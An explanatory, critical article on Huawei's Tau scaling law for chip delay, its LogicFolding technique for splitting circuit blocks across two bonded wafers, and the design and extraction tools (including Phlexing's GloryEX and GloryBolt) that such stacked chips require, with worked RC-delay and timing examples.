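News reports overstated how much was new in the revision. The May version already contained measured density, clock speed and efficiency figures for the Kirin 2026, as well as a plan to use stacked logic in an Ascend AI processor around 2030. 羊城晚报's *华为“韬定律”V2版正式发布，在AI算力领域将“大展拳脚”* (2026) nevertheless credited the revision with the first measured data from a production chip, and TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* highlighted the Ascend plan.

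In May the abstract gave a "41% power-efficiency gain" for the phone chip, but in the English abstract of July, He Tingbo calls the same figure a 41% reduction in power at equal performance. The wording matters because a chip that does the same work with 41% less power does 69% more work per unit of energy, whereas a 41% gain in work per unit of energy would cut power by only 29%.

ChinaXiv listed the May version of He Tingbo's paper as awaiting peer review. A follow-up paper from September, *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026), cites the work as an article in the August issue of *Science China Information Sciences*, so it has probably passed some review. But it is a perspective, an article in which an author argues for a direction, and reviewers could hardly have repeated the measurements because the chip was not yet on sale.

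### Moore, Dennard and time

Moore's law is the observation, first published by Gordon Moore in 1965, that the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling. The doubling period is usually given as about two years. The law describes a trend without giving a physical reason for it.

Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out in 1974, explains why shrinking transistors used to make chips faster without making them hotter. If a transistor's dimensions and supply voltage shrink by the same factor k, its capacitance and switching delay also fall by k, so it can run at k times the frequency. Switching power is proportional to CV²f (capacitance, voltage squared, frequency), so it falls by k². The transistor's area also falls by k², so a chip packed with the smaller transistors gives off no more heat per square millimetre than before.

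That stopped working around 2005, when chipmakers could no longer lower the voltage in proportion to transistor size. They kept shrinking transistors, but He Tingbo writes that the returns have flattened beyond the 7-nanometre generation. Designing a 2-nanometre chip can cost more than $1 billion, and the cost per transistor in the most advanced chips is now rising. Huawei reached the limits of shrinking early because it did not have extreme ultraviolet lithography.

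She concludes from this history that the real benefit of shrinking transistors was saving time. Smaller transistors switched faster, and signals had less far to travel on denser chips. If so, shrinking is only one way to save time.

He Tingbo calls her roadmap economically viable but doesn't give any costs. For decades Moore's law also made each transistor cheaper, which is why a phone can hold billions of them. Stacking two layers of silicon puts more transistors on each square millimetre of footprint, but the factory still has to process the silicon for both layers and then join them.

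Dennard's rules do support her on wires. When a short wire shrinks by a factor of k in every dimension, its capacitance falls by a factor of k, but its resistance rises by the same factor because the cross-section shrinks faster than the length. Its RC delay therefore stays the same while the transistors get faster. The delay gets worse in a wire that must still cross the whole chip, because its length stays the same, its resistance rises by a factor of k² and its capacitance hardly changes.

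### The four levels

He Tingbo defines a τ for each of four levels. The table draws on her paper and the announcement that Huawei (2026) published on the day of the keynote.

| Level | What τ measures | Time range | Ways to shorten it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Device | How long a transistor takes to switch | Picoseconds to nanoseconds | Strained silicon, in which charge moves faster; better gate materials; new transistor shapes; less resistance and capacitance in the shortest wires |
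| Circuit | How long a signal takes along the wires between gates | None given | Better metals and insulators; above all, shorter wires through stacking |
| Chip | How long computing and memory access take | Nanoseconds to microseconds | Changes to the processor's architecture, its memories and its internal network; software designed together with the chip |
| System | How long chips take to exchange messages and synchronise | Microseconds to seconds | Network layout and communication protocols, such as Huawei's UnifiedBus for AI clusters |

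τ ranges over twelve orders of magnitude. It is mostly resistance times capacitance only at the device and circuit levels. At the upper levels, it just means delay. For example, two processors in a data centre may wait for each other because of a queue, a protocol or badly divided work, none of which has an RC value.

### How do the delays combine?

He Tingbo writes the relation between the levels as

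τ = f(τ_transistor, τ_circuit, τ_chip, τ_system)

and does not say what the function f is. She explains that the τ of each level builds on those of the levels beneath it, plus whatever overhead the level itself introduces. On that reading the system's τ already contains the other three, and it is unclear why f needs all four.

No single formula could work for every machine. Suppose a task takes 2 microseconds of computing and 8 microseconds of communication. If the processor must finish one before starting the other, the task takes 10 microseconds, and doubling the computing speed saves 1 microsecond. If the two overlap completely, the task takes 8 microseconds, and faster computing saves nothing.

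A design change can even improve one measure of time while worsening another. For example, an operation might need 1 nanosecond of logic, plus 0.05 nanoseconds for each register the result passes through. Done in one step, it takes 1.05 nanoseconds. If designers split it into five equal steps, each step takes only 0.25 nanoseconds, so the clock can run 4.2 times as fast and the processor can finish far more operations per second. But a single result now takes 1.25 nanoseconds, 19% longer than before. Whether τ went down depends on whether the designer means the time per step or the time for the whole operation.

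He Tingbo comes close to conceding this when she discusses benchmarks. She wants each workload to have a profile instead of a single score. The profile would give the dominant delay at each level and the room left to improve it, so that companies invest where the delay is largest. This is sensible engineering, but a list of delays no longer unifies the levels in one number.

### Why wire length matters

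The case for the law is strongest at the circuit level, where the physics is simple. A plain wire of length L, with resistance r and capacitance c per micrometre, has total resistance rL and total capacitance cL, so doubling the length doubles both and quadruples their product.

The full product RC overstates the delay, because the charge for the near end of the wire does not have to pass through the resistance of the far end. A short piece of wire at distance x from the start carries only the charge for the capacitance beyond it, c(L − x). Adding up the contributions of all the pieces gives a time constant of ½rcL². An exact calculation of when the far end reaches half its final voltage gives

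delay ≈ 0.38rcL²

With illustrative values of 10 ohms and 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre, a 100-micrometre wire has a resistance of 1,000 ohms and a capacitance of 20 femtofarads. Their product is 20 picoseconds, and the delay is 7.6 picoseconds. Halving the wire's length to 50 micrometres halves both its resistance and its capacitance, which cuts the delay by three quarters, to 1.9 picoseconds.

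Designers do not leave long wires plain, however. They insert repeaters, small amplifying gates that restore the signal along the way. If they cut the wire into n equal segments and each repeater adds a delay t, then

total delay = 0.38rcL²/n + nt

Adding repeaters shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The best number of segments is proportional to L and gives a total delay of 2L√(0.38rct), which grows with L instead of L².

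With the same values, a plain 1-millimetre wire has a delay of 760 picoseconds. Dividing it into 20 segments reduces the total to 78 picoseconds if each repeater adds 2. A 500-micrometre wire with 10 segments has a delay of 39 picoseconds. Halving the length therefore cuts the delay by half, rather than by three quarters as it would for a plain wire, because repeaters had already removed most of the quadratic penalty. The shorter wire also needs half as many repeaters, which saves area and power.

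In the September paper, He Tingbo reports that stacking shortens the wires on the affected paths by 20% in typical processor cores, and by up to 70% on some critical paths. Under the formulas above, shortening a wire by 20% reduces its delay by 36% if it has no repeaters, but only by 20% if it does. The clock period shrinks by a smaller percentage because it also includes gate delays and setup time. If wires with repeaters account for half of the period, the period falls by 10%.

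The vertical connections between the layers add resistance and capacitance of their own. He Tingbo therefore requires designers to check, layer by layer, that

τ_benefit > τ_penalty

Shortening the plain wire in the example from 100 to 50 micrometres saves 5.7 picoseconds, so stacking is worthwhile only if the vertical connection adds less delay than that. She reports that Huawei has passed this threshold for critical paths in phone chips and for memory. Memory is a natural candidate because, according to Silicon Semiconductor's report of her keynote, wires and communication cause more than 70% of the delay in a modern one-megabit block of SRAM, the fast memory inside processors.

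### Is it a law?

Moore's law became useful to the industry because it came with a rate. A maker of factory equipment could work out what density its customers would want in four years and plan for it. He Tingbo does offer a rule of this form:

τₙ₊₁ = τₙ/α

Here n is the number of generations and α is the factor by which delay shrinks, which varies by application. Based on Huawei's production experience, she puts α at about 1.3 a year for phones and similar devices, about 1.5 for safety-critical autonomous systems, and up to 10 for AI workloads. The paper does not specify which delays Huawei measured to get these numbers.

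The clock speeds in the same paper do not match a scaling factor of 1.3 a year. The main core of Huawei's phone processors went from 2.6 GHz in 2023 to 2.75 GHz in 2025, a gain of 2.8% a year. The Kirin 2026 reaches 3.1 GHz, 13% more than its predecessor, and Huawei plans to reach 4 GHz in 2029. If clock periods shrank by a factor of 1.3 every year from 2025, the 2029 chip would run at 7.9 GHz.

The 1.3 may refer to the time a phone takes to complete whole tasks. In September He Tingbo reported that at full speed the Kirin 2026 beat its predecessor by 18% on a processor benchmark, 42% in graphics frames and 141% in AI operations per second. An average of these gains could be 30% or a very different figure, depending on how they are weighted. The AI block went from one large core and two small ones to four large cores, and extra cores can raise output without shortening any signal's path.

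The figure for AI, a factor of 10, is even harder to use. He Tingbo writes that the total computing power of AI systems grew about a millionfold over the past decade, or a factor of 4 a year. She expects the integration of AI hardware to grow more than a hundredfold between 2026 and 2035, or at least 1.7 times a year. These quantities are different from τ, but neither suggests that a factor of 10 is a realistic rate for planning.

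Huawei's most quoted forecast is that its high-end chips will have a transistor density equivalent to a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. This is also its boldest promise, and it is based on density even though Huawei wanted to replace density with time as the measure of progress.

The evidence for the law's track record is thin too. Huawei says it used the law to design and mass-produce 381 chips in six years. Yet the first chip with stacked logic, the technique the law is best known for, is the Kirin 2026. Nearly all of the 381 must be conventional chips that engineers improved by conventional means, and almost any improvement to a chip can be described as reducing some delay. He Tingbo's list of results meant to show that the thesis has held up also includes a forecast that density will rise "toward" 400 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031.

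The law also covers less than Dennard scaling, which addressed both speed and heat. A computer that runs ten times as fast on ten times the power still satisfies the Tau law. He Tingbo points this out herself and calls for a separate discipline of using some of the time saved to lower voltage and power.

The Tau law is best understood as a design method with a set of company targets attached. Her descriptions mostly fit this reading. She calls the deeper claim methodological, and in September she called the law a campaign to drive τ down generation after generation. Huawei can miss its targets. If the Kirin 2029 runs at 3.5 GHz, that will count against Huawei's roadmap, but it will not refute the law, because the law doesn't specify how fast the chip would be.

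### Is it new?

Dan Hutcheson of the chip analysis firm TechInsights was among the bluntest critics. In *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* (Hutcheson, 2026), published ten days after the keynote, he wrote that "there's little new here" and joked that Huawei had just learned electrical engineering. Others saw the announcement as mainly about advanced packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon into one product. Futurum's *Does Huawei’s Tau Scaling Law Challenge the Logic Leadership* compares Huawei's progress in packaging with that of TSMC and Intel.

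The critics are right that the physics isn't new. Engineers have calculated RC delays for decades, and the idea of stacking circuits to shorten wires is also old. *Arch2030*, a 2016 report on the future of computer architecture research, lists shorter connections through three-dimensional routing, lower delay, and better energy efficiency among the benefits of stacking.

He Tingbo argues that the novelty is the shared target. She says process engineers, circuit designers and system architects can now debate the same quantity in the same units, and an improvement at one level counts only if it improves the whole system. In her example, Huawei's engineers designed optical links for AI clusters without the heavy signal processing that would have kept transmission errors very rare. They had the communication protocol tolerate more errors instead, which saved power and cost. A team responsible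 only for the link would have had little reason to accept more errors.

It is a good example of cooperation between levels, but such cooperation was not a new idea either. Researchers at the British chip designer Arm wrote in *Stack up your chips* (Sinha, Xu and colleagues, 2020) that stacked chips would force the industry to end the traditional separation between processor architecture, circuit design and manufacturing. A common unit is also not enough to give engineers a common target. All these engineers measured delay in seconds long before 2026, but they had no way to decide whether saving ten picoseconds in a circuit is worth more than saving a microsecond in the network. He Tingbo would have to specify f to give them one.

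In September, He Tingbo wrote that sceptics see the same transistors in the new chips and conclude that nothing fundamental has changed, but that the integrated circuit, too, mattered because of how engineers joined transistors together. Her argument supports what Huawei has built better than it supports the law. techsoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* reports that AMD already stacks memory on its processors, whereas Huawei splits a single block of logic across layers, which is much harder. If there is a real advance here, it is in manufacturing and design and does not depend on the law.

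The law has nonetheless shaped what Huawei wants from its software suppliers. In the May paper, He Tingbo complains that today's design tools treat area, timing and power as separate goals. She calls a toolchain built around τ the most important investment of the coming decade, and reports that Huawei has preliminary tools of its own. She asks for software that is "3D-native" and for "τ-aware signoff". He Qing later used both phrases in the title of his talk.

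## How does LogicFolding work, and what does it demand of design tools?

LogicFolding splits one block of circuitry across two layers of silicon, so a signal can drop a few micrometres to the other layer instead of crossing the block along a metal wire. He Tingbo defines it as a design method that divides digital, analog and memory circuits among stacked layers to improve performance, power and area together. In the Kirin 2026, the first chip built this way, engineers folded only selected critical paths.

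### From one circuit to two tiers

According to He Tingbo's September paper, Huawei's engineers started with the busiest blocks of the phone chip, such as the AI and graphics processors, and looked for the longest and slowest wires in each. They then redesigned each block to fill two tiers, assigning every gate to the upper or lower one. Ordinary wires still connect gates on the same tier, but a wire between tiers needs a copper pad on each tier, at the point where the pads will meet.

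The factory makes the tiers as two separate wafers, each with its own transistors and metal layers. It turns one over so the metal sides face each other, aligns the wafers, presses them together and slowly heats them. The oxide surfaces merge into one insulating layer, while the copper pads expand towards each other and fuse. The finished stack has silicon on both outer faces, so power and outside signals must pass through one of the tiers in vertical copper connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs).

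A factory could instead cut one wafer into dies and place them one by one on the other wafer. He Tingbo prefers bonding whole wafers because pick-and-place machines come from packaging plants and are accurate only to about a micrometre, whereas wafer factories align patterns to within a few nanometres. Export controls may also have influenced the choice. B.W. Yang of National Tsing Hua University, quoted by techsoda, says equipment for placing single dies is under strict American, Dutch and Japanese controls, while Huawei can get wafer bonding machines more easily.

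When whole wafers are bonded, however, the factory can't leave out the bad dies. If 80% of the dies on each wafer work and the faults are independent, only 64% of the bonded pairs have two working dies. He Tingbo reports a yield close to 100% with built-in spares, but that figure seems to describe the bonding and not the circuits on the two tiers.

### Bond pitch and the gear ratio

The pitch of the bonds is the distance from the centre of one pad to the centre of the next. In the Kirin 2026 it is 1.5 micrometres. Whether that is fine enough depends on the wires that the pads must connect, so He Tingbo uses a ratio:

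gear ratio = hybrid bonding pitch / top-metal pitch

The top-metal pitch is the spacing of the wires in the uppermost metal layer, which is about 720 nanometres for Huawei. The Kirin 2026 therefore has a gear ratio of about 2.1. At a ratio of 1, every top wire can have a pad directly above it. At higher ratios, some signals must run sideways to reach a free pad, which adds back some of the wire length that folding saved.

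| Bond pitch | Gear ratio with 720 nm top metal | Bonds per mm² | Where |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 μm | 13.9 | 10,000 | Some of today's most advanced logic chips |
| 1.5 μm | 2.1 | 444,000 | Kirin 2026 |
| 1 μm | 1.4 | 1 million | Kirin 2027 test silicon |
| 720 nm | 1.0 | 1.9 million | Huawei's goal within three years |
| 480 nm | 0.67 | 4.3 million | Later goal, to reach lower metal layers |

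Silicon Semiconductor reported from the keynote that the ratio has to stay below three for LogicFolding to work effectively. The paper treats three as a rough guide, and He Tingbo wrote in September that no formula gives the right density. Huawei's trial designs showed good results at 1.5 micrometres, and the results improved at 1 micrometre and again at 720 nanometres.

Fine bonds need accurate alignment, and Huawei allows an error of at most 0.5 micrometres. If the pads were 0.75 micrometres wide, half the pitch, an error that large would leave only a third of each pad's width touching the pad opposite. Huawei also builds in spares, because the Kirin 2026 has 50 million bonds and even a failure rate of one in a million would leave 50 dead connections per chip.

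### What folding saves

If designers divide a square block with side a evenly between two tiers, each tier has an area of a²/2 and a side of a/√2, or about 0.71a. The footprint halves, and a wire that ran the full length of the block becomes 29% shorter. By the wire formulas in the previous section, the wire's delay falls by half without repeaters and by 29% with them.

In real blocks, wires can shorten by more or less than 29%. The gates don't shrink, so neighbouring gates stay as far apart as before and the short wires between them get no shorter. A few long wires can shorten by much more than 29%, because designers can put two gates from opposite edges of the block directly above each other. This probably explains why He Tingbo reports savings of up to 70% on some critical paths but only 20% in typical cores.

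The footprint rarely halves either, because each TSV takes up silicon and needs a transistor-free zone around it, and designers leave space for gates that the software adds later. The Kirin 2026's processor core takes up 62.5% of its predecessor's area, according to techsoda. That makes its sides 21% shorter, close to the 20% reduction in wire length.

*CU-3D* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports layouts of ten folded designs and compares five of them with flat versions. It uses a model of a 7-nanometre process and a bond pitch of 0.5 micrometres. In the table, slack is how long before its deadline a signal arrives.

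| Design | Footprint | Total wire length | Power | Gain in slack on the worst path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rocket, a processor | −35.6% | −0.4% | −12.5% | 18 ps |
| AES, an encryption block | −36.6% | +3.9% | −4.9% | 3 ps |
| Mini | −36.7% | −11.0% | −15.3% | 22 ps |
| s35932, a test circuit | −39.4% | +15.4% | −13.7% | 28 ps |
| Ariane133, a processor with 133 memory blocks | −40.0% | −8.7% | −7.8% | 1 ps |

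Every design became smaller and used less power, but two needed more wire. The timing gains are also weaker than they look, because the software improved the single worst path while others got worse. Wang and colleagues added up the shortfalls at the ends of all paths that missed their deadline and found that the total had grown by 35% in Mini, 42% in Rocket and 76% in Ariane133.

The gains also did not come from faster wires, as the theory predicts they would. In Ariane133, wires cause 62% of the delay on the slowest paths, yet this design gained only 1 picosecond. For Mini and AES, the researchers compared paths with the same start and end in both versions. Gate delay fell by 71 and 64 picoseconds, while wire delay rose by 9 and 14. They could not isolate the cause because the software may have chosen different gates along those paths. The results show that a shorter block doesn't automatically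 contain faster wires, but they don't refute Huawei's figures, which come from other circuits and from engineers who picked the paths to fold.

### How folding differs from stacking

AMD, Intel and TSMC already sell or manufacture stacked chips, but they mostly stack complete dies. AMD's 3D V-Cache puts a memory die on a processor. TSMC joins the two by placing single dies on a wafer, according to SemiAnalysis. In its MI350X AI processor, AMD moved the circuits for input, output and interconnection to a lower die. According to Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026), Intel joined the parts of its Ponte Vecchio graphics processor with tiny solder bumps and is now moving to direct copper bonds, for which it developed 18A-PT, a version of its newest process.

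Huawei rotating chairman Xu Zhijun compared stacking to laying one sheet of paper on another and LogicFolding to folding a single sheet, according to 凤凰网. The comparison describes the design process better than the chip itself, because both methods use two separately made wafers. In V-Cache, a stacked design, the boundary between processor and memory is fixed, so two teams can agree on a map of the connections and design each die with ordinary 2D tools. In a folded block, designers can split the logic between tiers, so a signal may leave a register on one tier, pass through gates on both and end on the other.

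Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Huawei's work innovative but said that TSMC was ten years ahead in 3D packaging, 凤凰网 reported. Huawei is ahead on one measure, bond pitch. TSMC is at 6 micrometres and plans 4.5 for 2029. Huawei's pitch of 1.5 micrometres fits 16 times as many bonds per square millimetre as a pitch of 6. But fine pitches are easier to achieve when bonding whole wafers, and the Belgian research centre imec had bonded test wafers at 400 nanometres by 2023. TSMC's method lets customers combine dies of different sizes and test them before bonding.

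Imec's broader idea for stacked chips, called CMOS 2.0, would divide a processor by function and make each layer with the process that suits it best. One layer might hold dense logic, another fast logic that drives long wires, and a third memory, with a power network on the back. LogicFolding bases the division on signal paths instead, and both tiers can use the same process. CMOS 2.0 would be harder for design software to handle, because moving a gate to another layer would change its speed and size as well as its position.

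### Choosing a tier for every gate

A tool for designing flat chips never has to assign gates to tiers. Suppose a block has two clusters of four gates, A1 to A4 and B1 to B4. Each gate in cluster A takes up 2 units of area, and each gate in cluster B takes up 1. Every gate is wired to every other gate in its cluster, and a single wire joins A4 to B1. The slowest path runs from A1 through A2, A3 and A4 to B1.

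| Arrangement | Area, upper / lower | Footprint | Bonds | Tier changes on the slowest path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| A above, B below | 8 / 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with A4 moved down | 6 / 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| The same, with A2 moved down | 6 / 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Keeping the clusters whole needs only one bond but leaves half the lower tier empty, since both tiers must have the same outline. Moving one gate down balances the areas. A4 is the better choice because it already connects to the lower cluster. If A2 moves instead, the slowest signal goes down, up and down again. Eight gates allow only 256 arrangements, so a program could try them all, but each extra gate doubles that number, and a real block can have millions of gates.

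This choice had a large effect on a JPEG compression circuit that Wang and colleagues tested. Their first method divided the gates evenly within each small region of the chip, which split up connected clusters. When they balanced only the total area of the two tiers, the number of data signals crossing between them fell from 6,211 to 561. Wire length dropped by 21%, and timing on the worst path improved by 346 picoseconds. The researchers still warn against simply minimising bonds or wire length, because the AES and s35932 circuits ran faster with more wire.

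That result also helps in interpreting Huawei's bond counts. Only 10 to 15% of the Kirin 2026's 50 million bonds, or 5 to 7.5 million, carry signals. A finer bond pitch gives the software more places to route signals between layers, but the software can still choose bad ones.

### Placing and routing both tiers

Many existing methods work around tools built for flat chips. Shrunk-2D, which Wang and colleagues list among earlier work, shrinks the gates and wires so that an ordinary program can arrange them all in the folded footprint, then divides them between tiers. Snap-3D reduces the height of the gates and represents the tiers as different rows of a flat chip. 钛媒体's *韬（τ）定律对EDA提出哪些新要求?* (2026) quotes Peking University's criticism of another common shortcut, in which designers assign each module to one die after synthesis and lay out the dies separately. The software then cannot move an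 individual gate to the other tier when it finds a timing problem.

Even a wire's length is hard to estimate before its bond is placed. Suppose two gates, one on each tier, are 10 micrometres apart when seen from above. Chip wires run only in two perpendicular directions, so if the nearest free bond is 4 micrometres along the line between the gates and 3 to the side, the wire needs 7 micrometres on one tier and 9 on the other, for a total of 16 instead of 10.

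Free bonds can be scarce because the power grid uses some of the same space. In one 6-by-6-micrometre window, Wang and colleagues counted 144 possible positions. Data or clock signals could use 56 of them, power connections could use 48, and obstacles blocked the other 40.

The order in which the tiers are placed also affects timing. In the JPEG circuit, placing the lower tier first left the worst path 1.58 nanoseconds late, while placing the upper tier first left it 0.55 nanoseconds late. The better order may differ between circuits, which is a good argument for software that places both tiers at once.

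### One clock for two tiers

The clock signal has to reach every register at nearly the same moment. It spreads through a tree of wires and amplifying gates called buffers, and the difference in arrival times is called skew. In a folded block, the tree needs branches on both tiers. One bond per register would use up positions that data signals need, but a single bond for the whole upper tier would require a long second tree there.

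Wang and colleagues divide the upper registers into groups and give each group its own bond. Their software builds the upper branches of the clock tree first, measures their delays, and then builds the lower part to match. If a data signal occupies the only suitable bond for a clock group, the software may move the signal. In the JPEG circuit, planning data and clock bonds together improved timing on the worst path by 87 picoseconds.

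Huawei reports that folding shortened the clock wiring on one processing block by 28% and cut its buffers from 43,600 to 19,000. On a representative core, folding reduced clock skew by 25%. Huawei also adjusts the skew after manufacture, which alone raised the phone chip's performance by more than 5%. Designers of flat chips also make such adjustments, but the size of the gain suggests that Huawei's tools could not predict clock arrival times exactly.

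### When the two wafers differ

Wafers vary, so the transistors on one may switch a little faster than intended, and the wires on another may have more resistance. All gates on a flat chip come from the same wafer, so they tend to be fast or slow together, and engineers check the design for a few typical cases. The tiers of a folded chip come from different wafers, so one can be fast while another is slow. With three cases per wafer, engineers have nine combinations to consider for two tiers and 27 for three.

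The mixed cases can break a design that passes all the others. A register must hold its old input for a short time after the clock tick, or new data will overwrite the old too early. For a signal from an upper to a lower register, this means:

clock delay (upper) + data delay ≥ clock delay (lower) + hold time

Suppose the clock normally takes 200 picoseconds to reach each register, the data takes 50 on the upper tier, and the hold time is 10. If both wafers are 10% fast, the new data arrives at 225 picoseconds and the old data must last until 190, so the margin is 35. If both are 10% slow, the margin is 45. But if the upper wafer is 10% fast and the lower one 10% slow, the new data arrives at 225 and the old data must last until 230, so the chip fails by 5 picoseconds. A slower clock would not help, because the hold condition does not depend on the clock period.

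The opposite combination reduces the chip's maximum speed. If the sending register's clock is 20 picoseconds late and the receiving register's clock is 20 picoseconds early, the signal has 40 picoseconds less to arrive, which is an eighth of the clock period at the Kirin 2026's 3.1 GHz.

He Tingbo acknowledges the problem, writing that wafers differ from each other materially more than parts of one wafer do, and that this affects clock distribution and hold margins most. Her remedies include spare circuits, compensation that adapts to the finished chip, and "τ-aware" sign-off. Wang and colleagues calculated their timing gains with typical transistors at one voltage and one temperature, and leave multiple combinations of these conditions for later work. Those gains are only 1 to 28 picoseconds, so differences between wafers could easily reverse them.

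### Checking across the bond

The final checks must also treat the two tiers as one chip. A wire can look correct on each tier and still be broken if its two pads don't meet. A pad can be too close to a power line on the other wafer, which a check of either layout alone would miss. Parasitic extraction and power analysis, which are Phlexing's field, have to cover both tiers and the bonds between them. Empyrean offers its Argus program for the physical checks.

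Software can also introduce errors late in the process. For example, it may insert a buffer that fits into a row of gates but has no path to the ground supply because a memory block interrupts the rail. Wang and colleagues therefore check both supply connections whenever their software inserts a gate. All ten of their layouts passed the design rule and signal connection checks, an advance over several earlier research flows, which left violations in the layout. But the design rules came from an academic model, and a commercial factory's rules would be a harder test.

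### What Huawei wants from toolmakers

In her May paper, He Tingbo calls for a "τ-native" toolchain that would treat the stacked dies as one continuous design. It would assign individual gates, rather than whole blocks, to tiers and place them throughout the stack using a single objective function. It would also close timing across the bond, accounting for the resistance and capacitance of the vertical connections, the empty zones around TSVs and the differences between wafers. She wants the toolchain to be open and to model several kinds of physics, so that designers can, for example, avoid placing one hot spot above another.

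She needs this mainly for the next stage. Huawei's preliminary internal tools were evidently good enough to fold selected paths in the Kirin 2026, but over the next decade the company plans to fold whole designs across three or more tiers. In September she wrote that folding processor cores requires advanced toolchains and long verification. She also wants TSVs to end at a lower metal layer, M6, which would free more than 30% of the upper routing space.

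On 15 October, Huang Yu, Huawei's chief EDA scientist, called tools the law's biggest challenge, referring to the full design flow, according to 凤凰网. Huang also called the circuit level, where LogicFolding belongs, the law's greatest innovation. The research supports Huang's assessment of tools, though an EDA scientist has reason to stress their importance. The same circuit on the same process gained or lost hundreds of picoseconds depending on how the software arranged it.

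In September 2026 UniVista presented 3DIC Designer, which it calls the first Chinese program for the physical design of three-dimensional chips. 凤凰网 reported that the program places individual gates across two or three folded dies and can handle designs with about a billion gates, but gave no results from a finished chip. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work in Hong Kong and mainland China, built their own flow on Synopsys's Design Compiler and Cadence's Innovus, which Huawei cannot buy without an American licence.

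Phlexing announced the linked toolchain only 40 days after Huang spoke. Its two products analyse a layout after other software has assigned the gates to tiers and placed them, so the announcement does not show that Huawei and its partners have solved partitioning and placement, on which most of the benefit of folding depends.

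## How do the two Phlexing tools, GloryEX and GloryBolt, work?

GloryEX calculates the resistance and capacitance of a chip's wires, and GloryBolt checks whether every gate gets a steady enough supply voltage. He Qing's talk and the reports on it describe what the two programs are for, but not their algorithms. But all such programs have to deal with the same physics, and the makers of competing tools have published more about their methods.

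### From shapes to resistors and capacitors

A circuit diagram treats a wire as a single point with one voltage. The *KLayout PEX Documentation* explains that the metal shapes in a real layout also act as resistors and capacitors, which the diagram leaves out. An extraction program reads the finished layout, calculates these resistances and capacitances from the factory's process data, and adds them to the netlist.

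Resistance is the easier part to calculate. A square of metal film has the same resistance whatever its size, because doubling the side doubles both the length and the width of the current's path. A wire 100 micrometres long and 0.05 micrometres wide is 2,000 squares long, so at 0.5 ohms per square its resistance is 1,000 ohms. The program then adds the resistance of each via, the vertical plug that connects two metal layers.

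Capacitance is harder because it depends on everything near the wire. For two parallel wires side by side, it is roughly

capacitance per unit length = ε × thickness / gap

where ε describes the insulator. With metal 0.1 micrometres thick, a gap of 0.05 micrometres and a typical insulator, each neighbour contributes about 0.05 femtofarads per micrometre. If the router moves the neighbours twice as far away, that contribution halves. Two wires of identical shape can therefore have quite different delays in different parts of the chip.

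A wire's effective capacitance also depends on its neighbours' signals. Suppose the 100-micrometre wire has a total capacitance of 20 femtofarads, of which 11 come from the neighbours on both sides. If the neighbours switch at the same time as the wire and in the same direction, their contribution drops to almost nothing. If they switch in the opposite direction, it doubles. The effective capacitance can therefore range from 9 to 31 femtofarads. Extraction programs list the capacitance between wires separately so that the timing analyser can account for neighbours that could switch at the same time as the wire.

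The extraction program outputs a network of small resistors and capacitors for each wire. To estimate the delay, the timing analyser can multiply each resistance by all the capacitance beyond it and add up the results. If the extraction program divides the example wire into four pieces, each with 250 ohms followed by 5 femtofarads, the estimated time constant is 250 × (20 + 15 + 10 + 5), or 12.5 picoseconds. The continuous wire has a time constant of 10 picoseconds. Using twenty pieces lowers the estimate to 10.5 picoseconds but makes the file about five times as large.

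### Field solvers and lookup tables

The most accurate way to calculate capacitance is with a program called a field solver. It sets one wire to 1 volt and all the others to 0, then solves for the electric field between them. The charge on each wire gives the capacitances, since charge equals capacitance times voltage. The solver then repeats this for the next wire. Some solvers save time by following random paths outward from the wire and averaging where they end, but halving the random error takes four times as many paths. Fully solving every wire on a chip with billions of transistors would take too long.

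Most extraction therefore uses values calculated in advance. OpenROAD, a free design flow, is a good example because its method is public. According to OpenROAD's *Parasitics Extraction*, engineers generate a rules file once for each process and corner (a combination of manufacturing and operating conditions). The program then measures the distance from a wire to its nearest neighbour and how densely other wires fill the layers above and below. It looks up these measurements in the file and interpolates between the stored values.

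Interpolation also introduces errors. Suppose the file lists a capacitance of 0.060 femtofarads per micrometre for a gap of 50 nanometres and 0.030 for a gap of 100. Linear interpolation gives 0.045 for a gap of 75. But if capacitance is inversely proportional to the gap, the correct value is 0.040, so the program's estimate is 12.5% too high. A finer table reduces the error but takes longer to prepare.

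Siemens, which sells the extraction program Calibre xACT, recommends the rule-based approach for most digital and analogue designs but acknowledges some loss of accuracy in complex layouts. Another shortcut is pattern matching, in which the program recognises a recurring arrangement of wires and applies stored values. Commercial products often combine methods. Synopsys's *What Is Parasitic Extraction* describes Rapid3D, a field solver inside StarRC that engineers can use as a reference or for greater accuracy. Synopsys also sells a separate solver, QuickCap NX, for checking rule-based tools and improving the data in factories' design kits.

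It is unclear which of these methods GloryEX uses. 网易 describes it as a tool for signal paths that converts "geometry into time" accurately and efficiently. Extraction converts geometry into resistance and capacitance, and the timing analyser then calculates delays from those. The phrase may be a slogan, or GloryEX may also calculate some delays itself. GloryEX needs a fast method to be useful on a large processor. To be accurate on a new process, it also needs reference values from a field solver, either Phlexing's or another company's.

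### What a 5% error does to timing

In this example, a chip has a clock period of 320 picoseconds, close to that of the Kirin 2026. On one path, the gates take 180 picoseconds, the wires take 120 and the setup time is 10, which leaves a margin of 10. The extraction program, which could be GloryEX or any other, has underestimated the wires by 5%. The table is based on the assumption that half of the gate delay comes from charging the wires, so that half grows with their capacitance.

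| Actual wires compared with extraction | Gates | Wires | Setup | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As calculated | 180 ps | 120 ps | 10 ps | 10 ps |
| Capacitance 5% higher | 184.5 ps | 126 ps | 10 ps | −0.5 ps |
| Resistance and capacitance both 5% higher | 184.5 ps | 132.3 ps | 10 ps | −6.8 ps |

In the last case the path takes 326.8 picoseconds, so the chip has to run at 3.06 GHz instead of 3.125 GHz. This 2% loss is several times the gain that some of the folded circuits in the previous section showed on their worst paths.

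Designers can't protect themselves by always assuming slower wires. That assumption makes them use larger gates than necessary, which wastes area and power. It can also hide a hold failure, because new data reaches the next register sooner than the program predicts.

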